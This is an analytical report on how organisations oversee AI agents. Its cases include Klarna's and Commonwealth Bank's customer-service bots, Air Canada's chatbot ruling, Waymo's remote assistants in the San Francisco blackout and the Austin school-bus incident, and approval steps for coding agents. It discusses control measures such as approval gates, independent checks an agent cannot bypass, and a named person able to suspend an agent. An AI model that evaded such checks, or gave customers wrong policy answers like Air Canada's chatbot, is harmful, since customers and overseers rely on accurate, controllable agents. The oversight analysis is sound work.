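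These scores are uncertain because they come from only 38 questions, and they may not apply to real teams. Simulated colleagues who share one model lack the different knowledge that makes real colleagues worth consulting. They also could see only each other's messages, not their other actions, which may have made the teams without a shared record unusually disorganised. The additions tripled the number of messages in the team of three, from about 6 to 18, and real people would have to find the time to write and read them.

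Unlike simulated colleagues, Gap's staff missed video calls, so a method that required everyone to meet at once left many of them with nothing to submit. An approval rule can fail in the same way if the approver is in a meeting, so it should cover few actions and name a substitute approver.

### What a role description should contain

Like new staff, an AI member needs a job description so that its colleagues know what they can leave to it. The description also has to cover things that a person would learn by asking around. The following invented example is for an agent that helps a small marketing team.

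| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Write and revise advertisement texts, and suggest pictures. |
| Tasks left to people | Choose the picture and decide which advertisements to run. |
| Information | The client's brief, past advertisements and their results, but no customer records. |
| Actions without approval | Edit drafts in the team's folder. |
| Actions with approval | Publish an advertisement or spend money. The campaign manager approves, or her deputy if she is away. |
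| If nobody answers | The advertisement stays unpublished. |
| Evidence required | A source for every factual claim, with a link to the page. |
| Objections | Tell the campaign manager if an instruction conflicts with the brief, and wait for her decision. |
| Person responsible | The campaign manager answers for everything the team publishes. |

Teams should define an AI member's tasks much more narrowly than "marketing assistant", because a title that broad doesn't show which parts of the job the AI does well. Ju and Aral's agent was better at text than at pictures, and the tool at Procter & Gamble helped people think of ideas but not choose between them.

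The information an agent has matters as much as the tasks it is given. Copilot had to draft Gap's plans from a conversation, so it lacked the facts that nobody had mentioned. If an agent cannot have the information a task needs, because it is confidential or nobody has written it down, a person should do the task or supply the missing facts first.

Whether the agent needs approval for an action should depend mainly on whether the team can undo it. A bad sentence in a draft takes a minute to correct, but thousands of people may see a published advertisement before anyone withdraws it. The agent in the advertising experiment could edit freely but not submit, which is a simple version of this rule. The rule works only if the person reads the advertisement before submitting it.

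One person should be responsible for the result, and she needs enough time and information to reject it. The description could therefore limit the agent to the number of advertisements she can read, even if it can produce many more.

The description should let people decide how to talk to the agent and in what order to work, unless a test shows that a particular method helps. It also needs a date and the name of the model. Ju and Aral's agent used GPT-4o and an image generator from 2023, so a rule based on their results that leaves pictures to people may already be out of date. When the vendor replaces the model, the team can give the new one a few old briefs and compare its work with advertisements whose results are already known.

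## Customer service with people for the exceptions

An office team can read an AI member's draft before anyone outside the team sees it. In customer service, an AI agent often answers the customer directly, and an employee gets involved only if the agent can't settle the case. This suits companies that receive the same simple questions many times a day. It gives staff more time for disputes and unusual problems, but they can correct only the mistakes that reach them.

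### When the agent hands over

Companies can use several kinds of rule to decide when a case goes to a person. The rules in this table are invented examples.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Transfer anyone who asks for a person. | Customers who don't know they can ask, or who give up first |
| Topic | Send debt problems, deaths and suspected fraud to staff. | A customer who has lost her job but asks only when her next payment is due |
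| Low confidence | Refer the case if the agent's estimate of being right is below 80 per cent. | Confident mistakes |
| Value at stake | Refer refunds above $50. | A large number of small wrong refunds |
| Repeated failure | Refer after two unsuccessful answers, or if the customer returns within a week. | A customer who believes a wrong answer |

A company can combine these rules, but each extra rule sends staff some cases that the agent could have settled. For some actions, the agent should not get to choose whether a check is needed. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* describes an invoice agent that settles small discrepancies within a limit the finance team sets and sends unusual ones to a person. A change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check that the agent does not control, so a fraudster who fools the agent still has to get past that check.

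A referral saves little time if the employee has to start again. ITPro recommends showing her what information the agent used and what it proposes to do. In customer service, she also needs to know why the agent referred the case, what it has already done and what it has told the customer. If it has promised a refund by Friday, she should know this before she decides whether to give one. She should also be able to open the whole conversation.

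A company also needs staff available to handle the exceptions. When many cases arrive at once, customers have to wait, and the staff may be as overloaded as the people who help robotaxis remotely. The company can offer to call customers back, but it then needs a rule for what happens to their accounts in the meantime, such as whether late fees stop.

### Klarna and the work of 700 staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claim for this design. In February 2024, it announced that its AI agent had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25 per cent fewer repeat enquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the same figures but does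 not independently confirm them, because OpenAI supplied the technology.

If 700 people had handled those 2.3 million conversations, each would have dealt with about 3,300 in the month, or one every three minutes of the working day. Many of the conversations must have been very short. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that customers often asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid. The claim of equal satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because the agent kept the easy questions and passed on the difficult ones, and a customer who learns that her payment arrived is easier to please than one in a dispute with a shop.

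*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the agent in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". The agent repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, though he praised it for not inventing answers.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. He promised that customers could always reach a person. The change was small at first, though many headlines presented it as a return to human staff. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance workers, and a spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had never relied on AI alone. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, several thousand people at outside companies were already answering its customers, and Siemiatkowski wanted to replace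 them with Klarna's own staff.

By November 2025 he was claiming that the agent did the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) compared this with Klarna's accounts, in which customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Costs could rise despite the saving, because the saving is measured against what Klarna thinks it would otherwise have spent. Klarna also had 32 per cent more active users, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The accounts do not show how much of that fall came from the agent.

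Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off staff who knew the company well. Siemiatkowski disputed the layoffs in an early 2026 interview, also reported by Customer Experience Dive. He said that Klarna had reduced its use of outsourced staff, and that the workers it stopped using moved to other clients and kept their jobs. Even if he is right, Klarna lost those workers' knowledge of its customers.

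He also described AI in that interview as the cheap service that everyone gets, and human contact as a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting some of its new staff from its customers and letting them choose when to work. He said satisfaction with these recruits was very high but gave no figure. Someone with a complicated debt may need a person more than Klarna's best customers do. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, signed in February 2026, the company offers a person or a callback to any customer whose problem the agent cannot resolve. Specialist teams take complex complaints, and staff can pause payments or write off a vulnerable customer's debt.

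Klarna has since given AI more to do. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a separate personal assistant that handles returns and bookings and drafts emails for the user to approve. So far, it is open to a small group of users.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, the largest bank in Australia, introduced a voice bot to answer simple questions and sort incoming calls. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

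The bank and the union disagreed about what the bot had achieved. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Both accounts could be true if the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while total calls grew by more than that.

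Even if the bank's figure was right, it hardly justified the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. Nine calls would fill a day only if each lasted nearly an hour, and the bot was taking the simple ones. If the bank expected the bot to take over more calls later, it was cutting jobs based on a forecast.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August 2025 the bank withdrew the cuts and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job or leave voluntarily. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's vague explanation that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had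 conceded that workloads had increased. This is better evidence than the union's account, because the union was campaigning against the cuts and the bank had nothing to gain from the admission.

The bot may have answered simple questions well even if the bank still needed as many staff as before, so the reversal does not show that the bot worked badly.

### Why closed contacts mislead

Companies often report the share of contacts that an agent closes without a person. Suppose an agent closes 70 of 100 contacts, but 15 of those customers come back because their problem is not solved. The agent has then settled at most 55 contacts, and staff have to deal with the other 45.

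The labour saving is even smaller, because the cases left for staff are harder. Suppose an employee needs 5 minutes for each of the 70 simple contacts and 20 minutes for each of the 30 hard ones. The 15 returning customers take 10 minutes each, because the employee first has to find out what the agent told them.

| | Staff time before the agent | Staff time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 70 simple contacts | 350 minutes | 150 minutes (15 returning customers) |
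| 30 hard contacts | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Total | 950 minutes | 750 minutes |

The agent closes 70 per cent of contacts but reduces the work by only 21 per cent. A manager who cut staff by 70 per cent would have 285 minutes of labour for 750 minutes of work. If she judged staff by cases handled per hour, they would also seem much slower, because they would be getting only the harder cases.

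The closure rate also counts customers who gave up. A company can raise it by hiding the button that connects customers to a person. If a customer asks about the same problem three times and the agent closes the conversation each time, a company that doesn't check for repeat contacts will count three successes.

A more useful measure is how many customers had their problem solved and did not have to contact the company again by chat, telephone or email. After customers contact its first-line support, Klarna asks them whether it resolved their problem and how satisfied they were. Surveys miss people who don't reply, and a customer may be satisfied with a wrong answer, so someone also has to check a random sample of closed cases.

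A company could compare the agent with staff fairly by sending each a random share of simple questions. This would avoid the problem with Klarna's satisfaction figures. It would also keep staff in practice, as Bainbridge recommended for the operators of automated plants.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

A company also has to choose which decisions an agent should make. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low if the data clearly determine the answer, and high if several answers are reasonable. Risk depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The paper's main example is One New Zealand, a telephone company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

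| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who decides | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | The agent decides and a person watches for patterns. | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | The agent acts within limits set by people, who handle exceptions. | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI try things out together. | Thinking of ideas for advertisements |
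| Strategic | High | High | People decide with analysis from AI. | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Most customer service decisions at One New Zealand seem to be in the consequential group. Its leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used this rule to decide which conversations need a person. Sebastian and colleagues do not explain how the company enforces the rule. One way would be to have ordinary software insert the price from the billing system, so that the agent never writes the number. The company also tries each agent on a small group of customers before extending it to more.

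Three requests to a company like Klarna show how the matrix might work. Telling a customer whether her payment has arrived is routine, because the answer is in the records and she can check it. Sending a refund to a new bank account follows clear rules but is consequential, because the money may be impossible to recover. Writing off the debt of a customer who has fallen ill is ambiguous and very important to her, so a person should decide.

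The third request does not quite fit the matrix. Sebastian and colleagues describe strategic decisions as having consequences for the whole organisation, and one customer's debt does not affect the whole organisation. A company that measures risk only by its own losses might therefore classify the decision as low-risk and let an AI agent refuse her. The matrix works better if risk includes harm to the customer. The matrix should also account for how often an error could be repeated, since an agent may misquote a price to every customer.

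The matrix sorts types of decision in advance, but a customer's question does not always show which type it involves. If a customer asks when her next payment is due because she cannot afford it, the agent may treat a serious problem as a routine one. A team that uses the matrix therefore still needs good triggers for a handover to a person.

The evidence for the matrix comes from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The executives could explain how they intended to divide decisions and why, but without a comparison group, their interviews cannot establish that the agents decided correctly, that customers were better off or that companies using such a system do better than others. Interviewing only executives can also leave out what staff experience. At Commonwealth Bank, managers and the staff answering the phones gave opposite accounts of the workload, and executive interviews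 would have captured only one of them.

One New Zealand's AI agents reportedly resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app. Like any closure rate, that figure can overstate how many problems were solved unless the company also counts the customers who come back. One New Zealand approved some of the material about it, and member companies fund the MIT research centre that published the work.

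### Air Canada's chatbot

Even an agent that only answers questions can create an obligation for its company. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

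In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, although Ivanova gives the repayment as $880.

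The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had relied on one of them. It did not treat the answer as a contract. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and a company that could show it had thoroughly tested its chatbot might have a better defence. But a company would be unwise to assume that it can deny responsibility for what its agent tells customers. The National Law Review asks, similarly, whether an agent that writes from a company email address could commit an employer to a leave arrangement.

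In the matrix, a question about fares looks routine because the policy determines the answer and the sum is small. But the chatbot could have given the same wrong answer to every bereaved customer who asked. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. A company needs its own record too, so that an employee who receives the complaint can see what the chatbot told the customer and honour it before the case reaches a tribunal.

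### A named person who can stop the agent

The ruling made Air Canada pay but did not settle who inside a company should prevent further wrong answers. A common proposal is to make one person responsible for each agent. At One New Zealand, every agent must have a named manager who answers for its results before it can start work. The chief financial officer was responsible for an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance manager on the AI team supervised it day to day.

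Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make tells ITPro that an agent should not be running unless a named person is responsible for it. ITPro adds that this person must have the authority to change the agent's work or suspend it. Most of the people ITPro quotes work for companies that sell software, so this is professional advice rather than a tested finding. It is still sensible, because a person who answers for an agent she cannot stop is only there to take the blame, as Green warned about human overseers in government.

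There is some disagreement about who should be responsible for an agent's work. The National Law Review places responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for a particular task. That may work when an office employee asks an agent for a report and can read it, but in customer service nobody deploys the agent for an individual conversation. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware argues in ITPro that responsibility should depend on who owns the process. The executive who approved the agent's role would answer for its design, and an employee who reviews a referred case would answer only for the decision she could actually make.

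The named person needs to see complaints, repeat contacts and corrected decisions as well as the closure rate. If her bonus depends on the closure rate, she has a reason to leave the agent running. She should also be able to stop part of the agent's work. After an error like Air Canada's, she could stop it from answering questions about refunds but let it keep looking up bookings.

Her power to stop the agent also depends on how many staff the company has kept. In the example of 100 contacts, switching the agent off would raise the staff's work from 750 minutes to 950, which they might manage for a few days with overtime. If the company had already cut its staff by 70 per cent, most customers would get no answer, and she would be under great pressure to leave a faulty agent running.

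## Robotaxis that ask a person for help

If a driverless taxi asks for help at a junction and nobody answers, its passengers and the traffic behind it may have to wait, so companies that run driverless vehicles employ people to answer their questions from a distance. Most of these remote assistants cannot steer or brake the vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares their job at the truck company Aurora with that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. The truck's software follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

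Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American robotaxi service in a similar way. Two events within four weeks exposed different weaknesses in this arrangement. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent more requests for help than the assistants could handle. In Austin in January 2026, an assistant sent a car the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

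### What the cars ask

Nobody continuously watches a Waymo car. If its software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of assistants, and one of them replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the reply as advice that the software can use or reject. The assistant then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that its cars' questions range from whether a car is clean to which path it should take around an obstacle. In one example, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The cars also ask for help in some situations they could confidently handle alone, as an extra precaution. Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before anyone answers.

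In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The specialists who deal with collisions and the police are all in the United States. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

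### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compares the replies.

| Company | Where assistants work | Typical one-way delay, in milliseconds | What assistants can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Advise. A tool for edging a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph had never been used outside training. |
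| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Advise, and drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | Advise |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Advise |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Advise |

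None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called this a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. That is reasonable, because a car that asks often may just be cautious. But without that number, nobody outside the company can judge whether 70 assistants are enough.

Markey's office is also concerned about delays. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote advice. An answer from the Philippines takes a tenth of a second longer to arrive than one from Arizona. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant must spend most of that time looking and replying. The extra tenth of a second therefore matters much less than whether an assistant is free.

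A stronger objection is that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. No other company in the investigation has a similar policy, though Waymo does train these assistants in local American traffic rules.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars stood in traffic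 waiting for an answer.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had coped early in the blackout, but requests for help built up towards evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, says each lasted at least two minutes. Only about 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once.

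People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

City staff had trouble reaching Waymo too. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. It told the hearing that it had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

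Waymo told both the public and the city that its assistants had been overwhelmed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives another cause, reporting that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. If that had been the main problem, more assistants would not have helped, but Waymo had little reason to invent an explanation that made its own planning look poor.

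### How long 800 cars would wait

Suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds to handle a request (an invented figure). Each assistant can then answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 assistants can answer 8,400, or 2.8 for each of Waymo's 3,000 cars.

If every car independently asks one question an hour, about 25 assistants are busy at any moment. The number varies by chance but almost never reaches 70, so the cars hardly ever have to wait.

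In a blackout, the same dark traffic signals prompt many cars to request help at once. If 800 cars send requests at the same moment and all 70 assistants are free, the assistants clear 70 requests every 30 seconds, and the last cars get their answer after six minutes.

| Cars asking at once | Assistants free | Time per request | Last car gets its answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 70 | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
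| 800 | 70 | 60 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 800 | 35 | 60 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 800 | 140 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 70 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |

The 800 cars in San Francisco entered the blackout area over a period of eleven hours, so they can't all have requested help at once. But a car that got through one junction might have had to request help again at the next, and assistants probably needed longer than usual to judge a crowded junction in the dark.

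The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers a car that is stuck behind another robotaxi, neither car moves. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and that a poor system could make delays much longer than the shortage of staff alone would.

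### While nobody answers

A six-minute wait would do little harm if the car were parked. Waymo says in its letter that the software stays in control while it waits, and that a car that loses its connection will look for a place to pull over. During the blackout, Waymo says, many cars were still connected but had not received an answer, and some of them waited in junctions.

Engineers classify a vehicle's autonomy as "level 4" if it can do all the driving within a defined area and handle its own failures without a person taking over. Smith thinks that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, the level below.

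Aurora says a truck that gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a better default, but harder to do in a city. A car at a jammed junction may have nowhere to go, so it has to decide before it enters whether to cross.

When Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals, they in effect needed an assistant's consent to cross. Waymo could instead have given the assistants only a veto. A car would have reported that it was treating the junction as a four-way stop, then crossed when its turn came unless an assistant objected within, say, ten seconds. A backlog would then have delayed each car by ten seconds rather than several minutes.

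The same rule would be dangerous at a school bus, where a car that gets no answer should stay where it is. The right default depends on the question, because waiting unnecessarily at a dark signal can block an ambulance, while doing so behind a school bus delays other drivers by a minute or two.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB reported preliminary findings about the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but has not yet determined the cause.

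At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop-sign arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way on the undivided road and stopped correctly. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

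The NTSB's account does not describe what the assistant saw. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus that faced oncoming traffic. But the three cars that passed between the Waymo and the bus could have briefly hidden the stop arms. A single picture could also have been taken while the flashing lights were off. Four other cars had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, and the assistant may have taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading.

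The wording of the car's question may have made a mistake more likely. The question covered two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A clearer question would cover only whether the stop arms were out and let the assistant answer that she could not tell.

### Why the car gave way

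Waymo says that its cars can reject advice, and Markey's office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. Even if they can, that ability may not have helped in this case. Waymo's example of a rejected suggestion involved a cyclist in the car's path, whom the car could detect itself. In Austin, the assistant supplied information that the car had requested because its software was uncertain. If no child was in the road at that moment, the way past the bus was physically clear, and a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

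If TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, conflicts with the air traffic controller, a fixed rule requires the pilot to follow TCAS. Waymo's car makes the final decision itself but depends on a human assistant for the fact that determines it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the car had formal authority (the right to decide) and the assistant had real authority (effective control over the decision).

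The software could have treated the answer as evidence rather than as the truth. Suppose, using invented figures, that it had estimated a 90 per cent chance that the bus was loading, and that assistants get such questions right 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the bus would be loading in 900, and assistants would wrongly answer "No" in 45 of those. In the other 100 cases, they would correctly answer "No" in 95. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, almost a third, would be wrong. With an estimate this high, the car should stay where it is after a single "No".

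If the software had rated both answers equally likely, only 5 per cent of the "No" answers would be wrong. That error rate is still high when children are crossing the road, so a car designed to be cautious would ask someone else or wait until the bus moved off.

### What has changed since

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts. Jain told the San Francisco hearing that the company can now message the whole fleet during a large outage, so cars do not need to ask for help at dark traffic signals. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also introduced a system for prioritizing problems and more training for its hotline staff. The company would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

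The school bus problem began before the January incident. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin for improperly passing school buses. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Waymo had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it finished correcting the software in November 2025, two months before the assistant's wrong answer.

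Another Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the software correction had been adequate. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The review is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March. A software correction might not prevent an incident in which the car stops properly but a person wrongly tells it that the bus has no active signals.

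On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The order may not be related to remote assistance, but stopping in a lane to wait for help is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street.

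Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and announced a bill. His office says the bill would set standards for where assistants work, how long signals take and what qualifications assistants need, and would require companies to report more. Those standards would probably not have prevented either event. The assistant in Austin was already in the United States, and the cars in San Francisco were waiting for an assistant to become free, not for a slow signal. The reporting requirement could help more if it covered how often cars ask for help and how long they wait.

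### Fewer questions, better questions or more staff

In a blackout, the most effective remedy is for the cars to ask fewer questions. In the invented example, doubling the staff cuts the longest wait from six minutes to three, while letting only one car in ten ask cuts it to one minute. Every car at a dark signal needs much the same answer, so it makes sense for Waymo to decide once and tell the whole fleet. But a mistake would then reach every car, so someone should check that decision more carefully than an answer to a single car.

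Asking fewer questions could also leave Waymo less able to handle the next surge. The company says in its letter that requests per mile have fallen and that staffing will change accordingly. If the usual number of questions and the number of assistants both halved, an ordinary day would run as smoothly as before. But if 800 cars asked at once about something new, the last car would wait about twice as long for an answer. The fleet is also growing, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts it at more than 4,000 cars. Seventy assistants could answer only 2.1 requests an hour per car, although Waymo may have hired more since February.

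More staff would help most with unforeseen problems. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to require backup assistants for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Keeping hundreds of people idle for a rare emergency would be expensive, but a company could train other employees and call them in. They would need regular practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

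A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Waymo could set a similar rule in advance. For example, it could stop accepting new rides in an area once the wait for an assistant exceeds one minute, while letting passengers already in a car finish their journeys. In San Francisco, such a rule might have stopped new rides well before the mayor sent a text message.

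None of this would have corrected the answer in Austin. Waymo needed a clearer question there, and a rule that one person's "No" is not enough to send a car past a bus it has stopped for. A second assistant would catch some mistakes, but two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. According to Waymo's letter, assistants who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. That may make them more careful, but it won't help the next assistant who gets the same confusing question.

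Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well as the power. The cars then couldn't reach a human assistant or receive a message from Waymo, so each would have to get out of the way of ambulances by itself.

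## Coding agents and the people who approve their work

While a Waymo car asks a person for help when its software is unsure what to do, a coding agent may ask for permission before almost every step. A developer describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on her computer. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software work accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by its customers' agents. Developers have therefore had more practice than most people at supervising agents, and the records of their work show how people handle having to give approvals all day.

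### Three chances to say no

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a "delete my account" button to a shop's website. She can approve or reject the plan, each action and the finished change.

If she asks for a plan, the agent reads the code and describes what it would do, normally without changing anything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, she can then edit the plan, send it back with comments or approve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, she also decides at this point whether to check each edit or let the agent continue alone. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage. If the plan would erase the customer's past orders, which the accounts department needs, she can fix that with one sentence.

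If a person approves each action, the agent stops before most steps that edit a file, run a command or connect to the network. The reviewer sees exactly what the agent is about to do, but only one step at a time, and may not be able to tell from a single line of code why the step is dangerous. Work also stops whenever the reviewer is away, because the agent waits for each answer.

The finished change is usually a "pull request", a proposal to add new code to the team's shared code. A colleague reads it, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for revisions. The team can usually reverse a change that causes trouble, but it cannot always undo what the program did to customers' data in the meantime. GitHub, a service where many teams keep their code, has its own coding agent, Copilot, and in effect treats the developer who asked Copilot for the work as its author. GitHub's *Review output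 from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count and someone else must approve the work.

### What experienced users do differently

Claude Code's users can let the agent run without asking for their approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

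People's trust may have become better calibrated as they learned what the agent does well, stopped checking every step and intervened when something went wrong. Anthropic favours a similar explanation, though it also mentions several others. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the study counted interruptions but not the mistakes that users missed.

Some of the increase in interruptions may follow from turning off approval requests. Suppose a new user receives five requests in a turn (an invented figure) and refuses each with a probability of 3 per cent, the average refusal rate Anthropic later reported. She then objects at least once in about 14 per cent of turns without interrupting at all. An experienced user who has turned off the requests and interrupts 9 per cent of turns objects less often. Interruptions can therefore rise while people intervene less overall.

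Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. (Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups.)

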